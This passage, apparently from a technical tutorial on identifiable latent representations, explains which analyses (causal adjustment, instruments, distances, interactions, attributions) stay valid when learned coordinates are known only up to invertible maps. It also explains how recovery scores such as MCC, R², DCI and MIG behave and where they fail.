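Suppose we observe T and Y, but only have a learned coordinate Ŵ = h(W) for severity. Define m̂(ŵ) = E[Y | T = t, Ŵ = ŵ]. The conditions Ŵ = h(w) and W = w select the same patients, so m̂(h(w)) = m(w). Therefore

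E[m̂(Ŵ)] = E[m̂(h(W))]
= E[m(W)].

The coordinate gives the correct average effect in the outcome's units, even though the scale of severity is unknown. This holds for any invertible h, including one that reverses the scale.

The same derivation works if W is a block of several confounders and h is an invertible map of the whole block. Each coordinate may then mix several confounders, as long as the coordinates together determine all of them. A theorem that recovers only blocks of factors can therefore be enough for adjustment, although it is too weak for reading the order of cases from a single coordinate.

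The block must not contain variables unsuitable for adjustment, such as effects of the outcome. In a simulation by Yao and colleagues, one version of the learned coordinate contained small amounts of two other factors that the outcome affected. The coordinate still predicted the true confounder with an R² of 0.94, but was not a valid substitute for it.

The formula also doesn't guarantee that every method of adjustment works. It is invariant under invertible maps of the confounder, but linear regression is invariant only under affine maps. Yao and colleagues adjust by linear regression in this simulation, yet describe the adjustment as invariant under invertible maps. In their simulation, the treatment equals the confounder W plus noise, and the outcome equals the treatment plus W plus noise. W and all the noise variables are standard normal. The true effect is 1. Linear regression gives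 1.50 without adjustment, 1 when W is added, and 1.48 when exp(2W) is added instead.

An analyst should therefore use a flexible method, such as comparing patients with similar ranks on the coordinate. Matching by rank gives the same comparisons on any monotone scale, and with enough patients it can make the groups as similar in severity as necessary. Each treatment must have some patients at every level of severity. This condition doesn't depend on the scale either.

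### When the instrument is a learned coordinate

If nobody can measure the confounder, an *instrument* can sometimes replace adjustment. An instrument is a variable that affects the treatment, is independent of the hidden confounders, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. For example, distance to a clinic might affect whether patients get a treatment but have no other connection to their health.

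Yao and colleagues show that applying an invertible map to an instrument gives another valid instrument. The three conditions for being an instrument are all statements about dependence or independence, possibly given other variables, so the proof at the start of this section applies to them.

They also derive the effect for a simple case. Suppose the outcome is Y = β·T + R, where R contains the hidden confounders and noise and is independent of the instrument I. For the learned coordinate Î = h(I),

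Cov(Y, Î) = β·Cov(T, Î) + Cov(R, Î)
= β·Cov(T, Î),

so Cov(Y, Î)/Cov(T, Î) = β on any scale. The ratio also requires Cov(T, Î) to be nonzero, a condition that Yao and colleagues do not state. An instrument can affect the treatment without being correlated with it, for example if the treatment is most common at middling values of the instrument. If the average treatment rises steadily with the instrument, no increasing map can make the covariance zero.

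An increasing map can still make the estimate much less precise. If I is normal and the average treatment rises linearly with it, replacing I with exp(2I) reduces the correlation with the treatment to about 27% of its original size, so a large study would need about 13 times as many patients for the same precision. Converting the coordinate to normal scores before computing the ratio removes this dependence on the scale.

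The formula assumes that each extra unit of treatment has the same effect. Suppose the first unit raises the outcome by 1 and the second raises it by 3. The instrument has three equally common values, which lead to 0, 1 and 2 units of treatment. If one laboratory codes these values as 0, 1 and 10, its ratio is 2.27. Another laboratory that codes them as 0, 9 and 10 gets 1.73. Both numbers are weighted averages of the two effects, and the weights depend on how the laboratory codes the instrument. Two laboratories with the same data and a valid instrument can therefore disagree on the average effect, even though they measure the treatment and the outcome in the same units.

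## Combining coordinates into sums, distances and predictions

Adjusting for several confounders at once works because it only requires finding patients with the same values. Other analyses add coordinates or measure distances between cases, for example to build an overall severity score or find similar patients. These calculations treat some amount of one factor as equal to some amount of another. If each coordinate has its own unknown map, the data don't determine which amounts are equal.

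### Sums and dominance

Suppose Laboratory B learns that its second coordinate is reversed and multiplies it by −1, so both laboratories' coordinates now increase with the factors. Both then score two patients by adding each patient's coordinates.

| Patient | A's coordinates | A's sum | B's coordinates | B's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1.1) | 1.1 | (1.0, 9.0) | 10.0 |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.7) | 1.4 | (4.1, 4.1) | 8.1 |

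Patient 2 has the higher score in Laboratory A and the lower score in Laboratory B, although the laboratories agree on which patient is higher on each coordinate. A sum of coordinates therefore can't be relied on even to rank cases.

The same reversal is possible whenever each patient is ahead on at least one coordinate, because an increasing map can make a lead on one coordinate as large as we like. The order of the two sums stays the same on every increasing scale only if one patient *dominates* the other, meaning that they are at least as high on every coordinate and higher on at least one. Every term in the dominating patient's sum is then at least as large as the matching term in the other's, whichever increasing scale is used.

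With a correlation of 0.8 between the two factors, one patient dominates the other in about 80% of pairs. With n independent factors, the share is 2^(1−n), which is half for two factors and about 0.2% for ten. Telling whether one patient dominates another also requires knowing every coordinate's direction.

The laboratories could agree on a total score by adding each patient's percentiles from a fixed reference sample. Both laboratories would give patient 1 a score of 50 + 86 = 136 and patient 2 a score of 76 + 76 = 152. But they would agree only by convention, since nothing in the data shows that ten percentile points of one factor matter as much as ten of the other.

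### Distances and clusters

Euclidean distance adds up squared gaps, so it has the same problem. Reversing a coordinate doesn't change the size of any gap, but stretching it does. In A's coordinates, a patient at the median of both factors is at (0, 0), and two others are at (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, −1). Their distances from the first patient are 0.71 and 1.41, so the one at (0.5, 0.5) is the nearest neighbour. In B's coordinates, the distances are 2.43 and 1.22, so the other patient is the nearest neighbour.

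The laboratories are certain to agree that b is closer than c to a only if b lies between a and c on every coordinate. The gap between a and b on each coordinate is then part of the gap between a and c. If b is not between them on some coordinate, part of that scale separates a from b but not a from c, and an increasing map can stretch that part to any length.

The problem is worse for an ordinary variational autoencoder, whose coordinates may also blend factors. In *Only Bayes should learn a manifold*, Hauberg (2018) rotates each point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. This leaves a standard normal distribution unchanged but alters the distances between points. Hauberg concludes that distances, straight-line interpolation and vector arithmetic on such coordinates are arbitrary, and that any success with them is luck or comes from unspecified aspects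 of the model. A theorem guaranteeing that the factors are separated rules out this rotation, but the remaining elementwise maps can still change which patient is nearest. Distances measured through the decoder avoid the problem, as *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* (2024) explains (see "Extra information that makes distances and magnitudes readable").

Clustering methods that use distances can group cases differently on different scales. Suppose three patients have values of 0, 0.6 and 1.1 on A's first coordinate, and B's values for them are 1, 3.3 and 9.0. If both laboratories run k-means with two clusters, A groups the second and third patients together, while B groups the first and second.

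Clustering methods based on copulas use only ranks, so increasing maps don't affect them, as *Automatic Differentiation in Mixture Models* (2018) notes. They can find clusters that appear in several coordinates at once. For example, if half of the patients are low on two factors and the other half are high on both, the ranks fill two opposite quarters of the unit square. But they can't find clusters in a single coordinate, because its ranks are always evenly spaced.

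### Principal components and standardising

In principal component analysis, the first principal component is the weighted sum of coordinates with the largest variance, where the squared weights add up to 1. For Laboratory A, this sum weights both coordinates equally and accounts for 90% of the total variance. Laboratory C stretches only the first coordinate, which then has a variance of about 2,926, compared with 1 for the second. Its first principal component is almost exactly the first coordinate and accounts for more than 99.9% of the variance.

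The usual remedy is to *standardise* each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the effect of any affine map, apart from the sign of its slope, but not the effect of a nonlinear one. After standardisation, C's first principal component accounts for 61% of the variance, compared with 90% for A.

Standardising doesn't correct the severity scores either. B's two coordinates have the same mean and standard deviation once their directions match, so standardising shifts and rescales both patients' sums by the same amounts, and patient 1 still has the higher score.

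### Straight lines between cases

Researchers often decode points along the straight line between two cases' coordinates to show what lies between them. Suppose one case is at (−1, 1) and another at (1, −1) on A's scale. A's halfway point is (0, 0), where both factors are at their medians. B's halfway point corresponds to (0.66, 0.66) on A's scale, where both factors are at about the 75th percentile. In the pictures of two balls, both balls would be higher in B's halfway picture than in A's.

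The laboratories follow different paths here, unlike in a traversal of a single coordinate, and may see different pictures. They agree only that each factor moves from one end value to the other without reversing direction.

### Interaction when the outcome has its own units

An observed outcome such as blood pressure can provide the missing rate of exchange between factors. Let m(z₁, z₂) be the average blood pressure of patients with those factor values. The factors do not *interact* if m is a sum of separate functions,

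m(z₁, z₂) = g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂),

because changing one factor then has the same effect on m whatever the value of the other.

Suppose m is smooth and every combination of factor values is possible. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that m then splits into a sum g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂) exactly when its mixed second derivative, ∂²m/∂z₁∂z₂, is zero everywhere. Differentiating such a sum with respect to one variable and then the other gives zero. Conversely, if the mixed derivative is zero, ∂m/∂z₁ doesn't depend on z₂, so integrating it over z₁ gives a function of z₁ plus a remainder that can depend only on z₂.

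Another laboratory has coordinates ẑᵢ = hᵢ(zᵢ). If kᵢ is the inverse of hᵢ, its version of the average is m̂(ẑ₁, ẑ₂) = m(k₁(ẑ₁), k₂(ẑ₂)), and the chain rule gives

∂²m̂/∂ẑ₁∂ẑ₂ = k₁′(ẑ₁)·k₂′(ẑ₂)·∂²m/∂z₁∂z₂.

If the maps and their inverses are smooth, the slopes k₁′ and k₂′ are never zero. The mixed derivative is then zero in one laboratory exactly when it is zero in the other, so whether the factors interact is invariant. The sign of the mixed derivative can also be read once each coordinate's direction is known, but not its size.

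An analyst can report the size of an interaction by comparing fixed percentiles. Suppose moving the first factor from its 10th to its 90th percentile raises average blood pressure by 10 millimetres of mercury when the second factor is at its 10th percentile, and by 25 when the second factor is at its 90th. The interaction is 15 millimetres of mercury, and it stays the same under any increasing transformation of either factor.

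The usual test for interaction, which adds the product ẑ₁·ẑ₂ to a linear regression, depends on the scale. Suppose blood pressure is exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) plus a constant, so the factors don't interact. A laboratory with the coordinates exp(z₁) and exp(z₂) correctly finds a product coefficient of 0. Laboratory A finds coefficients of about 1.65 for each factor and 1.61 for their product, because the factors are correlated and the product captures some of the curvature that the linear terms miss. A more reliable test first fits a flexible curve to each coordinate, then checks whether an interaction explains any of the remaining variation.

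### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

If the outcome is also a learned coordinate, its scale is unknown too, and some interactions can no longer be read. Suppose a trial measures a learned outcome y in mild and severe cases. In mild cases, the median of y is 1 without treatment and 2 with it. In severe cases, the median is 3 without treatment and 6 with it.

| Scale of the outcome | Effect in mild cases | Effect in severe cases |
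|---|---|---|
| y | 1 | 3 |
| ln y | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −1/y | 0.5 | 0.17 |

The four medians have the same order on all three scales, but the treatment appears to work better in severe cases on the first scale, equally well in both groups on the second, and better in mild cases on the third.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this problem in memory research. Suppose people's recall falls more between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another. This doesn't show that they forget faster in that condition, because the probability of a correct answer may be a curved function of the information stored in memory. Loftus shows that, depending on the curve, the loss of information could be greater in the first condition, equal in both, or greater in the second.

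A *crossover interaction* can't disappear in this way. Suppose a treatment raises the outcome in mild cases and lowers it in severe ones. An increasing map of the outcome preserves both directions and a decreasing map reverses both, so the two effects still have opposite signs, whereas additivity would require them to be equal.

The absence of an interaction can also result from the scale. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give the example of a 100-kilometre drive. Increasing the speed from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but increasing it from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, so two equal changes in speed produce unequal changes in travel time.

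They also describe borderline cases, in which a treatment affects one group and has exactly zero effect on the other. No strictly increasing map can remove this interaction, but a non-significant result doesn't prove that an effect is exactly zero, especially when scores are near the top or bottom of their range.

Wagenmakers and colleagues classified only four of the 66 significant interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* as clear crossovers. They also gave a questionnaire to 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, and only four of them recognised a removable interaction. Researchers who replace a familiar outcome with a learned coordinate may therefore draw conclusions about interactions that their data can't support.

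Partial knowledge of the scale can be enough to tell which effect is larger. Suppose we know that the true outcome is an increasing function of y that never becomes less steep as y rises. The gap from 3 to 6 is then still larger than the gap from 1 to 2, so the treatment has a larger effect in severe cases. Loftus makes the same argument for memory measures that rise more and more slowly as the stored information increases.

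### Additive conjoint measurement

When each factor has more than two levels, the order of the outcomes can reveal much more. Luce and Tukey showed in 1964 how to use this order to test whether an additive scale exists, and sometimes to determine that scale. Their theory is called *additive conjoint measurement*. The economist Gérard Debreu had developed a similar theory in 1960.

The question is whether some increasing function H of the outcome y makes it additive:

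H(y) = g₁(level of factor 1) + g₂(level of factor 2).

One requirement is that the levels of each factor have the same order at every level of the other, which rules out crossovers. Another is *double cancellation*, which Loftus illustrates with two tables of hypothetical recall probabilities that differ only in the last cell.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| q | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
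| p | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 or 0.55 |

Write rb for the outcome in row r and column b. Double cancellation requires that

if rb ≥ qc and qa ≥ pb, then ra ≥ pc.

To see why, let each letter also stand for the additive score of its row or column. The two conditions become r + b ≥ q + c and q + a ≥ p + b. Adding them and cancelling b and q leaves r + a ≥ p + c.

In both tables, 0.70 is greater than 0.65 and 0.45 is greater than 0.35, so double cancellation requires ra to be at least as large as pc. Since ra is 0.50, this holds when pc is 0.40. We can then build an additive scale by giving rows p, q and r scores of 0, 4 and 6, and columns a, b and c scores of 0, 2 and 3. The nine sums have the same order as the nine probabilities, including the tie at 0.50. When pc is 0.55, double cancellation fails, so no increasing map of the outcome can remove the interaction.

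Larger tables have more conditions of this kind. An analyst can use a linear program to search for row and column scores that reproduce the observed order, instead of checking each condition.

Sampling error can also create or hide violations. Birnbaum (1982) criticises a procedure that fits a monotone map to bring the data as close as possible to a theory's predictions, then tests for an interaction as if the map had not been fitted. The test does not correct for the fitting having already made the interaction small.

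The order of nine cells doesn't determine the scale completely. Row scores of 0, 5 and 8 with column scores of 0, 3 and 4 give the same order as before, but the gap between columns a and b is three times the gap between b and c, instead of twice. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* examines when a finite set of comparisons determines the scores up to an affine change.

If the levels are finely graded, we can construct equal steps directly. We start at levels a₀ and b₀ and choose a slightly higher level a₁ of the first factor. We then find the level b₁ of the second factor for which (a₀, b₁) gives the same outcome as (a₁, b₀), so the steps from a₀ to a₁ and from b₀ to b₁ have equal effects. Next, we find a₂ so that (a₂, b₀) gives the same outcome as (a₁, b₁). The step from a₁ to a₂ then has the same effect as the step from b₀ to b₁, and so as the step from a₀ to a₁. Repeating this produces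 a scale with equal steps. Only the zero point for each factor and the unit they share remain arbitrary.

Laboratories A and B would put this ruler's marks at the same cases, but the ruler measures g₁(z₁), the factor's contribution to this outcome, rather than z₁ itself. Equal steps in a factor's contribution to the risk of relapse may not be equal steps in its contribution to pain. So if an outcome is additive, we can add the factors' contributions to it, but we can't use it to determine a factor's own scale.

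### Predictors

A *linear probe* predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of coordinates, so its accuracy depends on the scale on which they are measured. If the outcome equals z₁, a probe on Laboratory A's coordinates explains all of its variance, but a probe on B's first coordinate explains only about 7%. A linear probe's poor accuracy is therefore no evidence that a coordinate lacks information about an outcome. Linear classifiers have the same problem, because the boundary of the group of patients with z₁ + z₂ > 0 is a straight line in A's coordinates but a hyperbola in B's.

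A *decision tree* repeatedly splits the cases by whether one coordinate is above or below a threshold. Each split depends only on the order of that coordinate's values. *Ranking Perspective for Tree-based Methods with Applications to Symbolic Feature Selection* (2024) therefore describes trees as unable to distinguish between monotone transformations of a feature. So trees trained by two laboratories will split the training cases in the same way, apart from how they break ties.

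The laboratories may still disagree about a new case that falls between two training cases. Galili and Meilijson (2016), in *Splitting matters*, consider a tree that separates training values of 2 and 10. A threshold halfway between them is 6. If the values are squared to 4 and 100, the halfway point is 52, or about 7.2 on the original scale. A new case at 7 is therefore above the threshold on the original scale but below it on the squared scale.

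In Galili and Meilijson's survey of software for the programming language R, *rpart* and *randomForest* split at the midpoint of the gap between training values, while *xgboost* and *ranger* split at the value below the gap. Splitting at the lower value gives the same split under any increasing map, but reversing the coordinate moves the split to the value above the gap. In their analysis, this rule could misclassify 9% of new cases after a split based on ten training cases, compared with about 4% for midpoints. With 100 training cases, the errors fell to about 0.9% and 0.4%. Converting the coordinate to quantiles of a large reference sample before training makes the midpoint correspond to the same case on any monotone scale.

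*Additive models* predict an outcome from a sum of flexible curves, one for each coordinate. If B's first coordinate is h₁(z₁), then B can replace A's curve g₁ with g₁∘h₁⁻¹ and make the same predictions. With limited data, though, their predictions may differ, because software usually fits smooth curves and a curve that is smooth on one scale may bend sharply on another. Fitting the curves to each coordinate's quantiles avoids this difference.

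### Gradients and attributions

An *attribution method* divides a prediction among the inputs to show how much each contributed. Suppose both laboratories predict the change in blood pressure with the same function, F = z₁·z₂, which Laboratory B rewrites in its own original coordinates. They want to explain the prediction of 2 for a patient at (1, 2) relative to the prediction of 0 for a *baseline* patient at (0, 0).

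| Method | A, first factor | A, second factor | B, first factor | B, second factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Baseline Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The *gradient* is the change in the prediction per unit of each coordinate. Changing a coordinate's scale by hᵢ divides its gradient by hᵢ′(zᵢ), so A and B agree on a gradient only when it is zero. A finds that the first factor's gradient is twice the second's, while B finds that it is about 15 times the second's.

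*Integrated gradients* instead add up the effect of each coordinate along a straight line from the baseline to the patient. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) note in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that affine maps don't change the result, so a temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A nonlinear map bends the line. If the first factor then completes most of its change before the second begins to change, nearly the whole prediction of 2 is attributed to the first factor. Increasing maps can produce almost any split between the two factors in this example.

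The *Shapley value*, which comes from cooperative game theory, switches each input from its baseline value to the patient's value in every possible order and averages the resulting changes. With baseline (b₁, b₂) and patient (x₁, x₂), the first factor's share is

φ₁ = ½[F(x₁, b₂) − F(b₁, b₂)] + ½[F(x₁, x₂) − F(b₁, x₂)].

This formula uses only predictions for combinations of the two patients' values, not distances or paths. An elementwise map turns each combination into the matching combination on the new scale, and the transformed predictor gives the same prediction for it. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) uses this in its proof that Shapley values don't change when the case, the baseline and the predictor are all transformed together. A map that mixed the coordinates could change the result, because combining the two patients' new values would produce different cases.

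The baseline must represent the same patient in every laboratory. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites experiments with integrated gradients in which changing the baseline from zero to the mean reversed the sign of most features' attributions. For learned coordinates, zero and the mean also represent different patients in different laboratories. Using a particular patient or the median of each coordinate as the baseline avoids this mismatch between laboratories.

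Another version of the Shapley value averages the predictions over everyone who shares the patient's values on the inputs already switched on, instead of using a baseline patient. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) proves that this version doesn't change under smooth invertible maps of each input. Such maps don't change who shares the patient's values, so each average is over the same people.

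In a finite sample, the estimate is invariant only if the analyst chooses similar patients by rank, as Amoukou and colleagues do by dividing each coordinate into ten groups by quantile. Sundararajan and Najmi tried averaging over patients within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, so their estimate depends on the scale.

This version can also give credit to inputs that the predictor never uses, if they are correlated with inputs it does use. In Sundararajan and Najmi's model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten inputs had no effect on the predictions but still received non-zero attributions. The baseline version gave them zero. Both versions are invariant, so the choice between them depends on whether we want to explain how the predictor works or how informative each factor is.

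The guarantee also applies only when a fixed predictor is translated from one scale to another. Amoukou and colleagues point out that training a new predictor on transformed inputs generally gives a different predictor. If A and B each train a linear probe, their Shapley values may differ because their probes make different predictions for the same patient.

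## Checking a learned coordinate against the truth or a second model

Every reading so far assumes that a learned coordinate is an invertible function of one true factor. Theorems guarantee this only if their assumptions hold and the model fits the distribution of the data perfectly. In practice, data are limited and training is imperfect, so researchers test their methods on simulated data, where they know the true factors. With real data, they can usually only compare one fitted model with another.

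In both checks, the analyst first matches each learned coordinate to a true factor or to a coordinate of the second model, then scores each pair with a measure that penalises every map except those the theorem allows.

### Matching the coordinates

The numbering of coordinates is arbitrary, so the analyst calculates the absolute correlation of every factor with every coordinate and chooses the one-to-one matching with the highest total. Picking the highest correlation first can miss this matching. Suppose factor 1 has correlations of 0.90 and 0.80 with two coordinates, and factor 2 has correlations of 0.85 and 0.20. Starting with the 0.90 leaves factor 2 with 0.20, for a total of 1.10. The other matching gives 0.80 + 0.85 = 1.65. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching without trying every one.

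The average correlation in the best matching is the *mean correlation coefficient*, or MCC:

MCC = (1/n) · max_π Σᵢ |Corr(zᵢ, ẑπ(i))|,

where π ranges over all reorderings of the n coordinates. The absolute value means that reversing a coordinate doesn't change the score.

### Pearson and Spearman give different verdicts

Suppose a factor z is standard normal and the learned coordinate is exp(2z). This is a perfect recovery up to a monotone map. The covariance of z and exp(2z) is 2e², and the variance of exp(2z) is e⁸ − e⁴, so the Pearson correlation is

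2e² / √(e⁸ − e⁴) = 2 / √(e⁴ − 1) ≈ 0.27.

The Spearman correlation is 1, because the two variables rank every case identically.

Now suppose the true factors z₁ and z₂ are independent and normal, and another model returns (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Each coordinate mixes both factors equally and has an absolute Pearson correlation of 0.71 with each. MCC with Pearson correlation therefore ranks this model, which has not separated the factors at all, above one that has separated them perfectly. With Spearman correlation, perfect recovery scores 1 and the equal mixture scores 0.69, so a score as high as 0.69 can mean that a model has completely failed to separate the two factors.

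Pearson correlation is suitable when a theorem identifies the latent variable up to an affine map, and Spearman correlation when it does so up to a monotone map. Spearman is too strict if the theorem allows any invertible map, because a map that reverses only part of the scale lowers the correlation. If a theorem guarantees recovery of only z², the analyst should compare the coordinate with z² rather than z, because z² has zero rank correlation with z when z is distributed symmetrically about zero.

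### R², DCI and mutual-information scores

*Linear R²* is the share of a factor's variance that a linear regression on all the coordinates explains, averaged over the factors. The equal blend scores 1, because adding and subtracting the two coordinates recovers both factors. Linear R² therefore can't show whether a model has separated the factors, but it suits theorems that guarantee recovery only up to a linear mixture, such as the basic iVAE theorem.

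For an elementwise guarantee, the analyst can instead fit a flexible curve that predicts each factor from its matched coordinate alone. The R² of this fit is 1 when the coordinate is an invertible function of the factor, and 0.5 for the equal blend.

The *DCI* scores measure disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. To calculate the disentanglement score, DCI-D, the analyst trains a predictor of each factor from all the coordinates and records how important each coordinate is to each prediction. Let pⱼ be the share of one coordinate's importance that goes to factor j. With d factors, that coordinate's score is

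D = 1 + (Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ) / ln d.

D is 1 if the coordinate helps predict only one factor and 0 if it is equally important to all of them. With two factors, a coordinate with 90% of its importance on one and 10% on the other scores only 0.53. DCI-D averages these scores, giving more weight to coordinates with more total importance. DCI-D tolerates any invertible map of each coordinate if the predictor is flexible enough, as decision trees usually are.

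The *mutual information gap*, or MIG, takes the two coordinates that share the most information with a factor and subtracts the smaller amount from the larger, usually dividing the result by the factor's entropy. Applying an invertible map to a coordinate doesn't change its mutual information with the factor, but it may change the estimate. If a continuous factor is recovered perfectly, its mutual information with its coordinate is infinite, so the analyst has to group the values into bins, and the score then depends on the bins.

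The table shows the large-sample scores for two independent normal factors.

| Score | Maps it tolerates | Both coordinates exp(2z) | Equal blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC, Pearson | affine, one coordinate at a time | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| MCC, Spearman | monotone, one coordinate at a time | 1 | 0.69 |
| Linear R², all coordinates | affine, including blends | 0.07 | 1 |
| R² of a flexible curve, matched coordinate only | any invertible, one coordinate at a time | 1 | 0.50 |
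| DCI-D with a flexible predictor | any invertible, one coordinate at a time | 1 | 0 |
| MIG with quantile bins | any invertible in principle, monotone with these bins | 1 | 0 |

Some papers choose a score to fit each guarantee. *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses MCC where its theorem separates individual factors, and R² after alignment where the theorem recovers the factors only as a group.

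### A test of the scores themselves

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) examined whether these scores can be trusted. They found 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning from major machine learning venues between 2020 and 2025. MCC was the most common score, used in 25 papers, followed by R² in nine and DCI in two.

They then tested the scores without training any models. They sampled factors, applied a transformation they chose, and treated the result as the learned coordinates. Because they knew exactly how each coordinate related to the factors, any misleading result had to come from the score itself and not from poor training. Most experiments used five factors and 1,000 samples, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

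The factors were independent, correlated, or linked by an exact equation. The transformations included separate linear and nonlinear maps of each factor, linear blends, sets of coordinates that omitted some factors or outnumbered them, and random noise.

Joshi and colleagues wanted a score to have four properties:

1. For a given transformation, it doesn't depend on how correlated the factors are.
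2. It is 1 if the coordinates capture every factor that can vary freely, and lower if one is missing.
3. Adding coordinates doesn't change it if the model recovers the same factors equally well.
4. It is close to 0 for coordinates that contain no information about the factors.

None of the scores had all four.

| Score | 1. Correlation | 2. Missing factors | 3. Extra coordinates | 4. Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
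| MCC, Pearson or Spearman | no | no | no | no |
| R² | yes | partly | no | yes |
| DCI-D | partly | partly | no | partly |
| MIG | no | no | no | partly |

### Correlated factors make a blend look separated

Two factors are enough to show why MCC lacks the first property. Suppose both have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and a model returns z₁ + εz₂ and εz₁ + z₂, where ε is between 0 and 1. The covariance of z₁ with the first coordinate is 1 + ερ, and that coordinate's variance is 1 + ε² + 2ερ, so

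MCC = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

With the blend fixed at ε = 0.5, the score is 0.89 if the factors are independent, 0.98 if their correlation is 0.8, and 0.99 if it is 0.95. By the formula, the score reaches 1 only in the limit as ρ approaches 1 or −1, although Yao and colleagues state that MCC would be 1 for a linear blend of causally related factors.

A model can even lose a factor completely and still get a high MCC. If both coordinates equal z₁ + z₂, they don't show how the two factors differ, yet MCC is √((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the factors. When ρ is 0.8, MCC is 0.95.

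The high scores are accurate in that a blend of two similar variables is similar to each of them. But the blending matters when someone intervenes on z₂ alone, because the coordinate that is supposed to track z₁ also changes. In a simulation, the analyst can detect the blend by training on correlated factors and scoring on new data where the factors are independent, provided the training data included enough unusual combinations of factor values. The blend with ε = 0.5 would then score 0.89 instead of 0.98, while a perfect model would still score 1.

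DCI-D has the opposite problem. It fell almost to 0 for even a moderate blend, so it distinguished blends from separated factors but hardly from useless coordinates. MIG gave perfect recovery a lower score when the factors were correlated. With five or more factors, the score fell from about 0.8 for independent factors to about 0.2 at a correlation of 0.99, because every coordinate then carries information about every factor.

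Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors, which is good advice if the theorem guarantees recovery up to a linear mixture. But R² can't test whether each coordinate tracks one factor, because a linear blend scores 1 no matter how correlated the factors are.

### Missing factors and extra coordinates

A model that recovered only one of ten factors got a perfect MCC, because the average covered just the matched pairs. Dividing the sum of the correlations by the number of true factors would give 0.1. R² fell in proportion to the number of independent factors missing. DCI-D also declined steadily in the experiment, although missing factors should not affect it in large samples, since a factor that no coordinate predicts gets no weight.

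A learned representation can omit a factor without losing information if the factors it keeps determine the missing one. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit described by temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and current times resistance gives voltage, so two coordinates for temperature and current contain all the information. R² and DCI-D accounted for a redundant factor when it was a function of one other factor, but no score did when it depended on several.

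DCI-D for a linear blend rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates per factor rose from 1.5 to 10, although the factors remained just as mixed. MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 as the number of coordinates each factor was spread over rose from two to ten. A model spreads a factor in this way when it represents an angle by its sine and cosine. Joshi and colleagues treat the drop as a failure of MCC because the coordinates together still determine the factor. But the low score is reasonable for a claim about single coordinates, since neither the sine nor the cosine alone determines the angle.

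### How noise can score highly

Even random numbers have some correlation with the factors in a finite sample. MCC picks the best match for each factor, and with more coordinates to choose from, the best match looks better. If m is the number of coordinates and N the number of samples, each correlation with noise has a standard deviation of about 1/√N, and the largest of m such correlations is roughly

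√(2·ln m / N).

Joshi and colleagues report that pure noise had an MCC of about 0.3 when m/N was 0.1, 0.5 when it was 0.2, 0.83 when it was 0.5, and 0.95 when it was 1. They advise against trusting MCC when m/N exceeds 0.1. Studies of language models often exceed this limit, because a layer of a model such as Llama can have 4,096 activations while researchers have only a few hundred labelled samples. A smaller benchmark with 64 coordinates and 500 samples also exceeds it.

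The warning is sound, but the score of 0.83 does not apply to every study with a ratio of 0.5. At that ratio, which here means ten coordinates and 20 samples, the formula from Joshi and colleagues predicts 0.48. They attribute the gap to approximations that work poorly in small samples. But with those sizes, a factor's highest absolute correlation with ten noise coordinates averages only about 0.43, so some other feature of the experiment probably raised the scores. The formula also doesn't depend on the ratio alone. With 4,096 coordinates, the expected noise score is only about 0.05 for 8,192 samples (a ratio of 0.5) and about 0.20 for 400 samples (a ratio above 10).

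Measuring the noise level directly is therefore safer. Joshi and colleagues recommend scoring a random or constant set of coordinates of the same size. Another way is to shuffle whole rows of the learned coordinates, so that each is paired with the wrong case, and repeat the full matching and scoring procedure. Shuffling keeps the coordinates' distributions and their dependence on each other, but breaks their connection to the factors. If real coordinates score 0.35 and shuffled ones score 0.30, the real score is weak evidence of recovery.

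The analyst can also use half of the samples to choose the matching and the direction of each coordinate, then calculate signed correlations on the other half. For pure noise, these correlations average zero, no matter how many coordinates there were to choose from.

Joshi and colleagues calculated R² on samples held out from the regression, so it stayed close to 0 for noise throughout. R² needed at least about 500 samples to be reliable for nonlinear maps, as did DCI-D in general. MCC usually settled by 100 samples when there were few coordinates.

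### T-MEX

Correlated factors cause trouble because a perfect coordinate for one factor also predicts the other. In the two laboratories' example, A's first coordinate explains 64% of the variance of the second factor, although it contains nothing of that factor beyond what z₁ reveals. Yao and colleagues therefore propose a score based on conditional independence, called *Test-based Measurement Exclusivity*, or T-MEX. For each factor zᵢ and coordinate ẑⱼ, it tests whether

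ẑⱼ is independent of zᵢ given all the other factors.

If ẑ₁ depends only on z₁, it is independent of z₂ given z₁, however strongly z₁ and z₂ are correlated. If instead ẑ₁ = z₁ + 0.5·z₂, it still varies with z₂ when z₁ is held fixed.

T-MEX is the number of entries in which two tables differ, so a lower score is better. The analyst fills in the first table, V, from the theorem, with a 1 wherever a coordinate should depend on a factor and a 0 elsewhere. The second table, Ŵ, has a 1 wherever the test finds a dependence. Like MCC in a simulation, T-MEX requires samples of the true factors. It can also evaluate a coordinate that is supposed to contain a block of factors, since V can have several 1s per coordinate.

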